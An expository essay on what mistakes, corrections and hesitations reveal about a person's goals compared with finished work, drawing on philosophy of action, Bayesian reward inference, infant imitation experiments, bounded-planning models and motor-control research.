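# What mistakes and corrections reveal about goals, compared with finished work

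## Mistakes, corrections and finished work as evidence of a goal

Goal inference means working out what someone wants from what they do. Psychologists study how people do this, teachers try to do it with students' work, and engineers build machines to attempt it. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, survey the kinds of human behaviour that a robot can learn from, such as demonstrating a task, picking the better of two attempts, pushing the robot off its path or switching it off. An observer may learn different things from a demonstration, which is finished work, than from a push, which is a reaction to something going wrong.

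An employee emails a colleague: "I can't make Thursday. Could we meet on Monday instead?" The draft had the words "which you have already moved twice" after "Thursday", but the employee deleted them before sending. Suppose the employee wanted either to avoid offending the colleague or to keep the message short. Someone trying to avoid offence will often delete the reproach as soon as they have typed it, for fear of sending it by accident. Someone trying to be brief will more often finish the message, see that it is too long, and cut the reproach along with whatever else can go. The colleague receives the same two sentences either way, but a person who had watched the typing would have a reason to favour one goal over the other.

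*Finished output* is the end product without its history, such as the email as sent. It can be a text, a program, a movement or a choice. A *process trace* is a time-ordered record of how someone made an output, including attempts, deletions, pauses and repairs. A language model's written reasoning is not a trace of a human's goal. A *correction* is a change that a person makes to their own or someone else's work because something was not as they wanted it.

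Two kinds of demonstration are easy to confuse. A *polished demonstration* is a performance of a task with the mistakes absent or removed, such as the same email typed straight through from a clean copy. A *teaching demonstration* is a performance shaped to show an observer the goal, and it may be less efficient for that reason. For example, a manager showing a trainee how to write tactfully might add "I know this date has been hard to fix", even though the message does not need that line.

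### Why a mistake needs an intention

The deleted reproach is grammatical and may well be true. It was a mistake only in relation to what the writer wanted.

In section 32 of *Intention* (1957), the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe describes a man who goes round town with a shopping list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys (the passage is quoted in full in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret Anscombe*). If the man's list has butter on it and he buys margarine, the mistake is in what he did, and nobody would correct it by crossing out "butter" and writing "margarine". If the detective writes down butter when the man has bought margarine, the mistake is in the notes. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret (1919–2001)* (1998) explains that the detective corrects his mistake by changing his list,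 while the shopper changes what is in his basket. Frost (2012), in *Mental Capacities and Their Imperfect Exercises*, prefers to speak of two standards of correctness, truth for a judgment and success for an action.

Margarine in a shopper's basket is neither right nor wrong by itself, and someone who sees only the basket will reasonably suppose that the shopper wanted margarine. If the shopper walks back to the shelf and swaps it for butter, the observer learns something about his shopping list without having read it.

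The observer, though, is in the detective's position. If the shopper's behavior doesn't match the observer's guess about the goal, either the guess is wrong or the shopper made a mistake, and the behavior alone may not be enough to tell which.

### Slips, faulty plans, mistaken goals and changes of mind

Norman (1981), in *Categorization of Action Slips*, defines a slip as performing an action that one did not intend. In one of his examples, a driver sets out for the fish shop. The route is almost the same as his usual drive home, and he misses the one turn that differs and ends up at home without fish. The finished output is misleading, since a car in the driveway suggests that he wanted to go home. The drive itself is no better as evidence, because it looks like any other drive home. If he corrected the mistake by turning round and going to the shop, that would reveal his goal.

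Norman reasons that catching a slip partway through requires a monitoring mechanism separate from whatever selects and carries out the act. This is a good reason to treat a corrected slip as stronger evidence of a goal than an uncorrected one, since the person has compared the act with the intention and found a mismatch.

It is easy to read too much into a slip. While leading a conference discussion, Norman said that a talk told the audience nothing of the "reputation", paused, and changed the word to "representation". A Freudian would hear a worry about the speaker's standing. Norman notes that the two words also begin and end alike and are the same part of speech, and he thinks most slips have several causes at once. A listener can be fairly sure from the correction which word he meant, but the wrong word is much weaker evidence of anything.

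How readily an observer should suspect a slip probably varies a good deal with the task. Anscombe thought mistakes in performance were rare exceptions, but Amaya holds in *Agency and Mistakes* that they are at least as common as episodes of weak will, which philosophers have written so much about. Norman had about 1,000 incidents to work from, which is plenty to classify, but a collection of incidents doesn't show how often slips occur per action.

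In *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, the psychologist James Reason distinguishes slips, in which people fail to do what they intended, from mistakes, a word he uses more narrowly than most people do, for cases in which they carry out their plan but the plan is faulty and doesn't achieve their goal. A physician who writes 5 milligrams instead of 0.5 has made a slip. A physician who applies the wrong formula when adjusting an antibiotic for a patient with kidney problems has made a mistake. Both prescriptions may show too high a dose, and a pharmacist could not tell from the number alone which kind of error had occurred. But the physician who slipped never intended to prescribe that dose, while the one who used the wrong formula did, as a means to treating the patient safely.

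A failed plan can be good evidence of a goal if the observer knows what the person believed. Amaya recalls the philosopher Donald Davidson's example of a traveller who boards a plane for London, Ontario, thinking that it is going to London, England. An observer who knows about this belief can identify the intended destination, while one who knows only the flight number gets it wrong. Failures due to chance are different, and Reason's definition of error, as reproduced by OSHwiki, an online encyclopedia of workplace safety, excludes them. If a power cut wipes out a paragraph, the writer has not deleted it, though a crude log might record the loss as a deletion.

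People can also pursue a garbled version of the right goal. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that means to spell "pear" with lettered blocks but stacks "paer". The mistake is in the tower the agent aims to build, since it puts every block where it means to and its plan works for building that tower. An observer can still infer the goal, because "paer" is so close to a word that someone might want to spell.

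A change of mind can leave the same record as a mistake. Amaya imagines someone who decides in the morning to have a milkshake at lunch, sees a cheap combination with a soda on the menu, and orders that without remembering the milkshake. Amaya counts this as a slip, since the person never gave up the earlier intention. Another customer might remember the milkshake and decide that the soda is the better deal. An observer would see the same order in both cases, but the morning's plan is still the best guide to what the customer wanted only if they forgot it. A deleted paragraph is ambiguous in the same way, because the writer may have been repairing the text or may have stopped wanting what the paragraph was for.

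### Reward inference

Weighing this kind of evidence takes a model of how goals lead to behaviour. A *reward function* is a numerical description of a goal that gives each outcome or action a score, and *reward inference* means working out a reward function from observed behaviour. The standard tool is Bayes' rule:

P(goal | behaviour) = P(behaviour | goal) × P(goal) / P(behaviour)

P(goal) is the prior, the probability that the observer gave to the goal before seeing anything. The left-hand side is the posterior, the probability after seeing the behaviour. The term P(behaviour | goal) has to come from somewhere, and Jeon and colleagues take it from the *noisily rational model*, which they call Boltzmann-rational and which is widespread in psychology, economics and AI. A person with reward function r picks option c from a set of options C with probability

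P(c | r, C) = exp(β × r(c)) / Σ exp(β × r(c′)),

where the sum runs over every option c′ in C. Better options are likelier but not certain. The number β sets how reliably the person picks well: at β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the person almost always takes the best option. Jeon and colleagues also derive the formula from a weaker starting point. If all one assumes is that a person's choices come, on average, within some fixed margin of the best available, this is the distribution that adds the least further assumption.

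The inference depends heavily on the set C, which contains every path the person could have shown in a demonstration, or every push they could have given in a correction. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid that has a rug and, on the far side, a goal square. A demonstration that skirts the rug and reaches the square is evidence about both the rug and the goal, because some alternative paths cross the rug and others never reach the goal. A correction that nudges the robot around the rug is evidence only about the rug, because every possible correction leaves the end point unchanged. The full demonstration is therefore more informative here. But the observer has to guess which options the person had, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess can make the inference worse.

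### The email in numbers

Goal A (avoid offence) and goal B (keep it short) each start with a prior of 0.5. If writers with either goal are equally likely to end up with the two sentences that the colleague received, the likelihoods cancel in Bayes' rule and the posterior for goal A stays at 0.5. The finished email therefore doesn't help the colleague tell which goal the writer had.

Now add a record of the typing. Suppose that, among writers who end up with this text, those with goal A delete the reproach on the spot with probability 0.6 and those with goal B with probability 0.1. The record shows an on-the-spot deletion. Then

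P(A | deletion) = (0.6 × 0.5) / (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.30 / 0.35 = 6/7, or about 0.86.

When two goals are equally likely, an observer has one bit of uncertainty. At odds of 6 to 1, about 0.59 bits remain, so the observer has gained about 0.41 bits of information.

The noisily rational model can supply the two probabilities. Once the reproach is on the screen, the writer can delete it now or type on and trim later. At β = 1, a 0.6 probability of deleting now under goal A means that deleting scores about 0.4 higher than typing on, and a 0.1 probability under the other goal means that it scores about 2.2 lower. If the scores stay the same and β rises to 2, the probabilities become 0.69 and 0.01, which raises the posterior for goal A to 0.98. At β = 0, both probabilities are 0.5, so the deletion gives no evidence about the goal. A correction by a careful, consistent person (high β) therefore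 deserves more weight than the same correction by an erratic one (low β).

The absence of the deletion is also evidence. It has probability 0.4 under goal A and 0.9 under goal B, so the posterior for A falls to 4/13, about 0.31. This update is justified only if the observer knows that the record is complete. If the writer retyped the email from a clean copy, the missing deletion is not evidence about the goal, and an observer who mistakes the polished version for the original drafting will become more confident in goal B without good reason.

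### Why a full trace cannot carry less than its output

The deletion appears 35% of the time and gives 0.41 bits of information about the goal. Its absence, the other 65% of the time, gives about 0.11 bits. The average, 0.21 bits, is the *mutual information* between the goal and the trace, which is how much learning one reduces uncertainty about the other. The mutual information between the goal and the finished email is zero.

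The trace would come out at least level with the output whatever the numbers. Write G for the goal, T for the full trace and O for the finished output. The trace runs up to the last keystroke, so anyone who has T can work out O. The chain rule, which the online notes *Mutual Information* set out, then gives

I(G; T) = I(G; O) + I(G; T | O).

The last term is the information about the goal that the trace adds for someone who already has the output. It cannot be negative, so I(G; T) is never smaller than I(G; O). Lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare state the general result that applying a function to a variable cannot increase the information it carries about something else. Xie, in notes for a course at Duke University, calls this the data-processing inequality and adds the condition for equality. Here, that condition is that the last term is zero, which means the history adds no information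 about the goal for anyone who has the finished work. In the email case, the last term accounts for all 0.21 bits.

The guarantee holds only on average. One in seven emails with an on-the-spot deletion comes from a writer who only wanted to be brief, and in those cases the trace misleads even a well-informed observer.

### Where the guarantee stops

It also assumes that the observer has the right model. Suppose another observer has the two probabilities swapped, and so believes that people in a hurry are the ones who delete on the spot. Faced with the same deletion, this observer computes (0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5) = 1/7 for goal A, and so is as confident in the other goal as the first observer was in goal A. If each observer always names the likelier goal, the one with the right model is correct in 75% of cases and the one with the swapped model in 25%. Someone who sees only the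 email and tosses a coin is correct in 50%, so the observer with the swapped model does worse with the trace than without it.

Using a wrong model of how a person's goal produces their behaviour is called *misspecification*, and it can be subtler than a swap. Alanqary and colleagues showed people a maze with three coloured gems, some behind locked doors, and single-use keys. In one run the agent heads for the red gem, spends a key on the first door without collecting the others it needs, and gets stuck at the second. People settled on the red gem as soon as the first door opened, although they could see that the agent would never reach it. When a program applied the noisily rational model to each move, its estimate shifted towards the yellow gem, the only one still reachable without a key. The same model interpreted "paer" as an attempt at "reap" rather than "pear", because "reap" was fewer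 moves away.

When the researchers gave the program a model that allowed for mistaken plans and actions, and also for mistaken goals in the block task, its answers closely matched people's, with correlations of 0.87 in the maze and 0.86 with the blocks. The simpler model matched people slightly better than the richer one on mistaken actions in the maze, and it handled planning errors in the block task well when they took only a move or two to undo. Noise therefore describes small slips fairly well, but not plans that fail. The observers also had an easier job because they chose among three gems or five words that the researchers had given them. Outside a laboratory, there are many more possible goals. Whether behaviour could single out one of them even in principle is the question of identifiability, which has its own mathematical literature.

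The inequality compares a trace with the output at the end of that same trace, so it doesn't rank a novice's trace against an expert's demonstration, which comes from a different person using a different process. Suppose that the manager's extra line, "I know this date has been hard to fix", appears in 95% of emails written to teach tact and in 5% of those written to teach brevity. With equal priors, checking for the line gives the trainee about 0.71 bits, more than three times the 0.21 bits from the deletion record, and requires only the finished email. If the manager had sent just the two bare sentences, the trainee would have learned nothing about tact from them, and would have learned more from a clumsier writer's deletions. Recording those deletions costs money, and 0.21 bits may or may not justify the expense.

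## How people read goals from failed attempts

To learn anything from the typing record of that email, an observer needs some idea of how tactful people and hurried people write. Observers usually have to get this from their own sense of how others plan and make mistakes. Developmental psychologists have looked for the beginnings of that sense in children under two.

### Toddlers who finish what an adult could not

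Meltzoff (1995), in *Understanding the Intentions of Others*, tested forty 18-month-olds with five toys that his laboratory had built so that no child could have seen them before. The toys were a dumbbell that came apart with a hard pull, a box with a recessed button and a stick to press it, a loop that fitted over a prong, a string of beads that went into a cylinder, and a plastic square with a hole that fitted over a post.

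Meltzoff randomly assigned the children to four groups of ten. One group watched an adult complete each act three times in about 20 seconds. Another group watched the adult try three times and fail in a different way each time. His hand slipped off one end of the dumbbell and then the other, or the stick came down to the left of the button, then to the right, then too high. He did not say or show on his face that anything had gone wrong, and these children never saw the dumbbell in two pieces. One control group received the toys with no demonstration. The other watched the adult handle the toys for just as long without performing or attempting the act, for example by pushing the ends of the dumbbell inwards. Every child then had 20 seconds with each toy, and a scorer who did not know the child's group counted the completed acts.

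Children who had seen only failures completed an average of 4.0 of the five acts. Those who had seen the acts completed managed 3.8, and the control groups managed 1.2 and 1.0. In both demonstration groups, eight of the ten children succeeded with the very first toy, so they hadn't needed a series of examples. They also didn't rely on trial and error, since they took only about 5 seconds after watching failures and about 4 after watching successes.

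The children who saw the failed attempts could have copied the failures rather than completing the action. Nine of the ten children who watched the adult's aimless handling copied at least one of the pointless movements, so children in the study were able to copy movements that achieved nothing. The dumbbell fit together tightly, so children's hands sometimes slipped off it, and when they did, the children pulled harder until it came apart.

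The averages of 4.0 and 3.8 do not prove that a failure is as informative as a success. The true difference could be about one act out of five in either direction, given the ten children in each group and the spread of scores Meltzoff reports.

To test whether the movements alone had suggested the act, Meltzoff built a device with mechanical pincers that gripped the dumbbell, pulled and slid off the end just as the adult's fingers had. Of sixty new children, half watched a person fail to pull the dumbbell apart and half watched the device. Both groups watched intently, but 60% pulled the dumbbell apart after seeing the person and only 10% after seeing the device. Meltzoff concludes that 18-month-olds connect goals with people and not with things. He leaves open whether they imagine an intention in the adult's mind or simply see human actions as aimed at something. Either would let them work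 out what the adult was trying to do.

### What the toys suggest by themselves

Huang, Heyes and Charman (2002), in *Infants’ Behavioral Reenactment of “Failed Attempts”*, argued that *affordances*, the uses an object makes possible, might explain much of Meltzoff's result. Anyone who sees a loop beside a prong, for example, may think of hanging it there. In Meltzoff's failed attempts, the beads touched the rim of the cylinder before they fell, while in his control condition they dropped to the table beside it. A child who watched the failures could therefore have learned which parts go together without thinking about what the adult wanted.

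Huang and colleagues made copies of the toys and tested forty 19-month-olds in London, again ten to a group. In a new condition, the infants saw the toy in its starting state for 10 seconds. The adult then performed the act behind a screen and showed them the result for another 10 seconds. With the box, they only heard the buzzer. A second experiment, with forty 17-month-olds, added a condition in which the adult held the parts still, about a centimetre apart, and then put them back. The researchers also recorded each infant's first action with a toy, reasoning that it reflects what the infant learned by watching, while later actions may reflect what the infant discovered while playing.

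The table gives the share of trials in which infants performed the target act.

| What the infants saw | Experiment 1, within 20 seconds | Experiment 1, first action | Experiment 2, within 20 seconds | Experiment 2, first action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completed act | 76% | 60% | 70% | 62% |
| Failed attempts | 54% | 32% | 44% | 24% |
| Start and end states only | 48% | 26% | 39% | 16% |
| Parts held close together | – | – | 48% | 28% |
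| Unrelated handling | 25% | 12% | – | – |

Infants who had watched failures did not do reliably better than infants who had seen only the start and end states, or only the parts held close together. Infants who had seen the completed act did much better on their first actions than all the other groups. Huang and colleagues take these results to mean that Meltzoff's effect could arise without infants reading intentions, though they don't deny that infants do so in everyday life.

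This is strong evidence against the idea that toddlers understand a failure as easily as a success, since the infants who saw the whole act were about twice as likely to do it straight away. They may still learn something from failures. Infants who saw failed attempts outdid those who saw unrelated handling, by 54% to 25%, and groups of ten are too small to establish that two conditions are equal. The pincer result is also hard to explain by affordances, because infants saw the same toy and nearly the same motion to no effect, although Meltzoff tried this with only one of his five toys.

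These experiments also allow a rough comparison between seeing only a finished result, as in the screened condition, and seeing only failed attempts to reach it. In both experiments, infants who saw the failed attempts did slightly better on first actions than those who saw only the result (32% to 26%, and 24% to 16%), but the differences are too small to rely on. Infants who saw both the process and the result reached about 60%.

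Huang and colleagues also discuss a 1999 study in which Bellagamba and Tomasello found that 18-month-olds completed more acts after watching failures than after seeing only the end state. The infants in that study never saw the toys in their starting state, which may account for the difference. The study's 12-month-olds seldom completed an act after watching failures. But in *12‐Month‐Olds Produce Others' Intended but Unfulfilled Acts*, Nielsen (2009) gave 44 infants of the same age new toys whose possible outcomes were easier to recognise. These infants completed the acts as often after failures as after full demonstrations, and more often than after watching an adult merely handle the toys.

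Nielsen's result suggests that the two explanations are partly compatible. If an infant can see what a toy might be for, only a few goals are plausible, and the adult's effort makes one of them more likely. In terms of Bayes' rule, the toy shapes the prior and the attempt supplies the likelihood. If the infant has no idea that beads could go into a cylinder, the failed attempt can't confirm that goal.

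### Accidents and refusals

The infants in Meltzoff's study had no explicit sign that the adult had failed. Huang and colleagues point out that an adult who drops a loop beside a prong might have meant to drop it there. *Fourteen- through 18-month-old infants differentially imitate intentional and accidental actions* (Carpenter, Akhtar and Tomasello, 1998) reports an experiment that gave infants a clearer signal. Twenty infants watched an adult perform two-step actions on objects that then did something interesting. The adult said "There!" to mark some actions as intentional and "Woops!" to mark others as accidental. The infants then had a turn at producing the result themselves, and they imitated almost twice as many of the intentional actions as the accidental ones.

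Affordances are a less natural explanation here, because the infants saw both kinds of action carried out in full. "Woops!" may simply put infants off, as a frown would, without their having any notion of an accident. Even so, the adult's brief reaction changed what the infants took from the action. A record of the adult's movements without the voice would have missed that information.

Behne, Carpenter, Call and Tomasello (2005), in *Unwilling Versus Unable*, kept the outcome the same and varied the reason for it. A woman handed toys to infants, but on some turns she did not give them the toy. Sometimes she was unwilling, and teased the infant with it or played with it herself. At other times she was unable, for instance because she accidentally dropped it. Infants of 9, 12 and 18 months showed more impatience, such as reaching or looking away, when she was unwilling. Six-month-olds showed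 no such difference. Teasing may provoke infants more than a fumble does, whatever they make of the woman's goal. Even so, the outcome alone could not have distinguished the two situations, because the infant got no toy in either.

### A planner that cannot see far ahead

These experiments do not show how an observer infers a goal from a slipped hand. Researchers can study this by writing a program that makes the same inference and comparing its answers with people's.

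The noisily rational model places errors in the acting. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, place them in the planning instead, on the grounds that nobody can think everything through before moving. Their simulated agent works like this:

1. When it has no plan for its current position, it draws a search budget, which is the number of states (possible situations in the puzzle) that it will examine before it has to move. With the usual settings, it carries on after each state with probability 0.95 and stops the second time it fails to carry on. That works out at 38 states on average.
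2. It searches outwards from where it stands. It picks the next state s to examine with probability proportional to exp(−f(s)/γ), where f(s) is the cost of getting to s plus a rough estimate of the distance from s to the goal. When γ is small, it nearly always picks the most promising state.
3. When the budget runs out, it sets off for the last state it picked, even if the goal lies well beyond.
4. When it arrives, or meets something that the plan did not cover, it goes back to step 1.

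An agent like this will sometimes walk up to a door and only then work out that it needs a key from the other end of the maze. It may also use up a key it can't get back. In both cases it does exactly what it planned.

The observer's problem is to run this process in reverse:

P(goal | moves) ∝ P(goal) × Σ P(plans | goal) × P(moves | plans),

where the sum runs over all the partial plans that the agent might have made. There are far too many to list, so the program works with a sample. It keeps a set of hypotheses, each pairing a goal with a partial plan, and extends the plans as new moves come in. Hypotheses that predicted the latest move gain weight and the others lose it. The share of the total weight that belongs to each goal is the program's estimate of the posterior. Ten hypotheses per goal were enough for the main experiments. Because the program extends a plan only when the agent's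 moves have outrun it, it doesn't have to solve the whole puzzle for every possible goal in advance.

### A dead end that identifies the goal

One of the puzzles is the gem maze described earlier, with its locked doors and single-use keys. The agent wants the red, yellow or blue gem, and begins by picking up a nearby key. That move fits all three goals, so the program can't yet infer which gem the agent wants. The agent then walks past the door that leads to the red gem without opening it, and the program rules out the red gem. Finally, the agent uses its key on the first door on the way to the blue gem. It should have collected two other keys from the bottom of the maze first, and now it is stuck, but the program infers from this move that it wants the blue gem.

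A little arithmetic shows why such a bad move can be such good evidence. Suppose that the blue and yellow gems are equally likely when the agent gets to the door. Suppose also that agents who want the blue gem stop planning too soon and waste the key there one time in five, while agents who want the yellow gem open that door one time in a hundred. Then

P(blue | door opened) = (0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 0.5) ≈ 0.95.

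Using up the key there is a mistake whichever gem the agent wants, but an agent that wants the blue one is far more likely to make it. An observer who assumed perfect planning would give the move a probability of zero under both goals. Applying Bayes' rule would then mean dividing zero by zero, so the observer could not use the move to infer which gem the agent wants.

Turning back can be just as informative. In another run, the agent picks up a key, moves on, and later goes back for a second key that it needs for the blue gem. The program at first rates the yellow gem as the more likely goal, then switches to blue when the agent turns round. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also tested a program based on the noisily rational model on this run. It still gave the yellow gem a high probability after the agent turned back, because under that model undoing an earlier move is quite likely to be noise.

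People judged these runs much as the limited-planning program did. Eight volunteers watched ten runs, six of them inefficient or failed, and gave their views on the goal every six moves. Across all ten runs, their average judgements correlated at 0.89 with those of the limited-planning program and 0.51 with those of the noisily rational one. On the run with the second key, the correlations were 0.99 and 0.80. The sample was small, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call it a pilot study.

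The results are more mixed on accuracy than on resemblance to people. A quarter of the way through the runs in the gem maze, the limited-planning program ranked the true goal first in 74% of cases, against 44% for the noisily rational program. By the three-quarter mark, the limited-planning program was still at 74%, while the other had reached 80%. In a computer-security puzzle with 20 possible goals, the noisily rational program was ahead throughout. However, it had a large advantage because the researchers gave it all the runs in advance so that it could work out good routes in time. Without that help, it did no better than guessing in the maze, which has around 100,000 possible situations. The clearest gain from modelling limited planning in the maze was therefore an earlier answer, which matters to anyone who wants to step in before the agent wastes its key.

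### Mistaken goals, plans and actions

Limited planning can't explain every failure. Alanqary and colleagues, whose locked-out red gem and misspelt "paer" came up earlier, let their simulated agent go wrong at three points. It can confuse its goal with something similar, it can stop planning too soon, and it can make a move that it did not plan. If g is what the agent really wants and g′ is what it actually aims for, the probability of the moves becomes

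P(moves | g) = Σ P(g′ | g) × P(plan | g′) × P(moves | plan),

with the sum running over every g′ and every plan.

For the tower that spells "paer", suppose an agent who wants "pear" garbles it into "paer" 2% of the time, and having done so produces the observed moves with probability 0.9. Suppose an agent who wants "reap" would produce the same moves, through some series of slips, with probability 0.001. The odds in favour of "pear" are then 0.018 to 0.001, or 18 to 1. Although garbling the word is unlikely, one such confusion followed by sensible moves is a better explanation than a series of slips.

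Alanqary and colleagues compared their full model with the noisily rational model and with versions of their own model that left out some of the three kinds of mistake. The full model explained people's answers better overall than any of these alternatives. Random noise already accounts fairly well for small slips, so the extra complexity helps mainly when someone carries out a bad plan correctly or correctly builds the wrong thing.

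### Failure and success side by side

Only a few of these studies compare failed and successful actions directly. In Hamlin, Hallinan and Woodward's *Do as I do*, 7-month-olds watched an experimenter act on one of two toys and then had a turn with the toys themselves. They reproduced the experimenter's goal whether or not the experimenter had completed it, as long as the action was clearly goal-directed. Brandone and Wellman's *You Can't Always Get What You Want* used a looking-time method, in which infants watch an event until they lose interest and then look longer at whatever seems new to them. Infants of 10 and 12 months recognised the goal in both successful and failed reaches, whereas 8-month-olds recognised it only in successful ones. Neither study found that infants recognised goals better from failed actions than from successful ones. The two findings are slightly at odds, perhaps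 because an unfinished action is easier to interpret than a failed one, or because choosing a toy is an easier test.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested their program on runs by perfect planners and by agents with limited foresight. Three-quarters of the way through a run in the maze, it ranked the true goal first in 80% of the perfect runs and 73% of the imperfect ones. In the lettered-block task, it did so in 80% of the perfect runs and 87% of the imperfect ones. The runs differed in length, and an agent that backtracks usually gives the observer more moves to go on, which may partly explain why the program did better on the imperfect runs in the block task.

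The program also relied on agents planning reasonably well, because very poor planners fail in much the same way whatever their goals. When agents in the maze gave up their searches much sooner, after about 8 states on average, the program's accuracy fell from 73% to 53%. Guessing among the three gems would score 33%. Accuracy rose to 90% when agents judged distances better than the program assumed.

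Meltzoff's experiment and both of Huang and colleagues' experiments kept the length of the display roughly constant, showing children three failed attempts or three completed acts in about 20 seconds. In Meltzoff's experiment, children produced the intended act about equally often after either display. In both of Huang's, their first action was more often the intended one after they had seen completed acts. For longer tasks, where someone has room to go wrong, notice and recover, the missing experiment would show observers the same number of moves from a flawed run and a flawless run towards the same goal.

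## What people correct, what they let stand and where they hesitate

People correct some errors and leave others, and an observer can learn from both. They also switch between options before settling on one, and take longer over some choices than others. A finished result shows little of this, because a well-corrected error leaves no mark and a choice looks the same whether it took one second or thirty.

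### Disturbing something to see whether the person restores it

In the 1970s, the control theorist William Powers described a way to find out what a person is trying to keep steady. He thought people act to keep some of the things they perceive close to a value they want, as a driver keeps a car in the middle of a lane. He called such a quantity a *controlled variable*. To test for one, an observer guesses a quantity and gently disturbs it. If the quantity changes as much as it would with nobody resisting, the guess was wrong. If it hardly changes, the observer looks for what the person is doing to cancel the disturbance, and checks that the person can perceive the quantity.

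Powers's demonstration uses two rubber bands knotted together. A demonstrator holds one end and a volunteer holds the other, and the volunteer has to keep the knot over a dot on a whiteboard. When the demonstrator pulls back, so does the volunteer. Someone who watches only the hands might think the volunteer is copying the demonstrator, and if they see only the knot at the end, they have no reason to think anyone was aiming for anything, because it is where it started. The volunteer's pulls reveal the goal, because without them the knot would have moved off the dot.

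The direction of the pull matters too. If the volunteer only wanted to keep the knot level with the dot, they would resist an upward pull but not a sideways one.

### Why uncorrected errors are evidence

In 2002, Emanuel Todorov and Michael Jordan built a theory of movement, *optimal feedback control*, around this difference. In their account, people keep estimating where their body is as they move, but correct only the deviations that interfere with the goal, because corrections take effort and add errors of their own. Researchers call this the minimal intervention principle. *Task‐dependent responses to muscle vibration during reaching* illustrates it with a boat that needs a firmer rudder correction against a gust in a narrow channel than at open sea.

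Suppose someone has to touch a vertical line with a fingertip, anywhere along its length. Partway through the reach, a nudge leaves the finger heading for a point x centimetres to the side of the line and y centimetres above where it was going before. The person can still shift the landing point by u sideways and v up or down. Let the cost of the outcome be

(x + u)² + r(u² + v²),

where the first term is the penalty for missing the line and r sets the price of effort. The cost is lowest when

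u = −x / (1 + r) and v = 0.

With r = 0.25, the person removes 80% of the sideways error and none of the vertical error. If the target were a dot, the cost function would also include (y + v)², and the person would remove 80% of both errors.

Now suppose the nudge was 1 cm straight up, and the finger lands 1 cm higher than it was going to. An observer who sees only where it landed can't tell whether the person wanted to touch the line or that exact spot, but one who also saw the nudge can. Someone aiming for that spot would not have been heading 1 cm below it before the nudge, and someone aiming for the lower spot would have moved most of the way back. The missing correction is therefore evidence against both dots and for the line.

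The same arithmetic turns the size of a correction into an estimate of how much the error matters. If an error has weight w in the cost, the person corrects a fraction k = w / (w + r) of it, so

w / r = k / (1 − k).

Correcting 80% of an error implies that a person gives the error four times as much weight as the effort of fixing it, and correcting half implies equal weight. The size of the correction shows only this ratio, so a person who leaves most of an error alone may not mind it, or may find it hard to fix.

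In *Target Uncertainty Mediates Sensorimotor Error Correction* (Acerbi, Vijayakumar and Wolpert, 2017), people reached to point at the centre of mass of an object while the researchers secretly shifted the image of their finger. When people were unsure where the centre was, they left some of the error uncorrected, even though they had ample time to compensate. Acerbi and colleagues explain this by assuming that people weigh accuracy against the effort of adjusting. People still wanted to hit the centre, so an observer who took the remaining error for indifference would be wrong about their goal.

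Laboratories now use something close to Powers's test, pushing lightly on a person's arm during a movement and recording how the muscles respond. According to *Distributed task-specific processing of somatosensory feedback for voluntary motor control*, the response depends on the instructions, the shape of the target, nearby obstacles and the urgency of the task, and it adjusts to these in under 100 milliseconds. People can't deliberately react that fast, so they are unlikely to be putting on the response for the experimenter. But the strength of a correction doesn't always show how much is at stake. *Sensorimotor feedback loops are selectively sensitive to reward* reports that only some of the body's correction mechanisms respond more strongly when people expect a larger reward.

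A large enough collection of finished movements can also reveal what matters. If someone touches the line fifty times, the landing points will vary more along it than across it. The person may have corrected sideways errors along the way, but *Stochastic optimal open-loop control as a theory of force and impedance planning* shows by simulation that the same pattern can arise without corrections, if the person tenses opposing muscles in advance so that the arm resists being knocked off the line. An observer who mistook this stiffness for correction could still be right that sideways errors mattered more, since the person would otherwise have little reason to stiffen the arm in that direction.

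### How much worse a large error is than a small one

*Dissociating error-based and reinforcement-based loss functions during sensorimotor learning* defines an *error-based loss function* as a description of how errors of different sizes are penalised. For example, people may mind a 4 cm miss four times as much as a 1 cm miss, sixteen times as much, or hardly more at all. In 2004, Konrad Körding and Daniel Wolpert found a way to measure this function by giving people an aiming task, controlling how lopsided the errors were, and working out the loss function from how people's average aim changed.

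Lopsided errors help because the best aim then depends on how the penalty for a miss grows with distance. Suppose 80% of a person's shots land 1 cm to the left of where they aim and the other 20% land 4 cm to the right. If the penalty grows with the square of the distance, the person does best to aim straight at the target, because the average position of the shots is then on the target. If the penalty grows in proportion to the distance, the best aim is 1 cm to the right, so that four shots in five hit exactly and the fifth misses by 5 cm. If it grows with the distance to the power 1.5, the best aim is about 0.7 cm to the right. The observer can therefore infer from the aim how the penalty grows.

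Körding and Wolpert found that the penalty people placed on an error rose roughly with the square of its size for small errors, and clearly more slowly than that for large ones. Rare, wild misses therefore influenced people's aim less than they would have under a squared penalty. This describes the goal more precisely than "hit the target", and no one could have inferred it from a single shot.

The method depends on what else might explain the aim. In this example, a person who earned a prize for each exact hit and nothing for a near miss would also aim 1 cm to the right, without caring about distance.

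### Switching before the final choice

People revise choices as well as movements. In *Search and Satisficing* (2011), Caplin, Dean and Martin recorded these revisions as they happened. On each round, students saw 10, 20 or 40 sums of money, each written in words as a string of three or seven additions and subtractions. The round began with an option worth $0 selected, and students could switch to another whenever they liked. In the main experiment, they earned the value of the option they had selected at a random moment in the two minutes allowed, rather than at the end, so they had a reason to always keep the best option they had found so far selected.

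The researchers knew the students wanted more money, so they could check how well final choices and switches each reflected that goal. Final choices reflected it poorly on the harder rounds. Among the 68 of 76 students whose switches were clearly not random, the share of rounds that ended on the best option fell from 89% with ten simple sums to 23% with forty complicated ones. Switches reflected the goal much better. Between 82% and 97% of selections, depending on the difficulty, were consistent with moving only to more valuable options.

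The difference arises because people can't prefer an option they haven't looked at. A student who ends on $9 when $14 was available may never have worked out the larger sum, so the choice doesn't show a preference for $9. But a student who moves from $6 to $9 has probably worked out both. Most students seemed to check one option at a time and stop at one that was good enough, which the economist Herbert Simon called satisficing.

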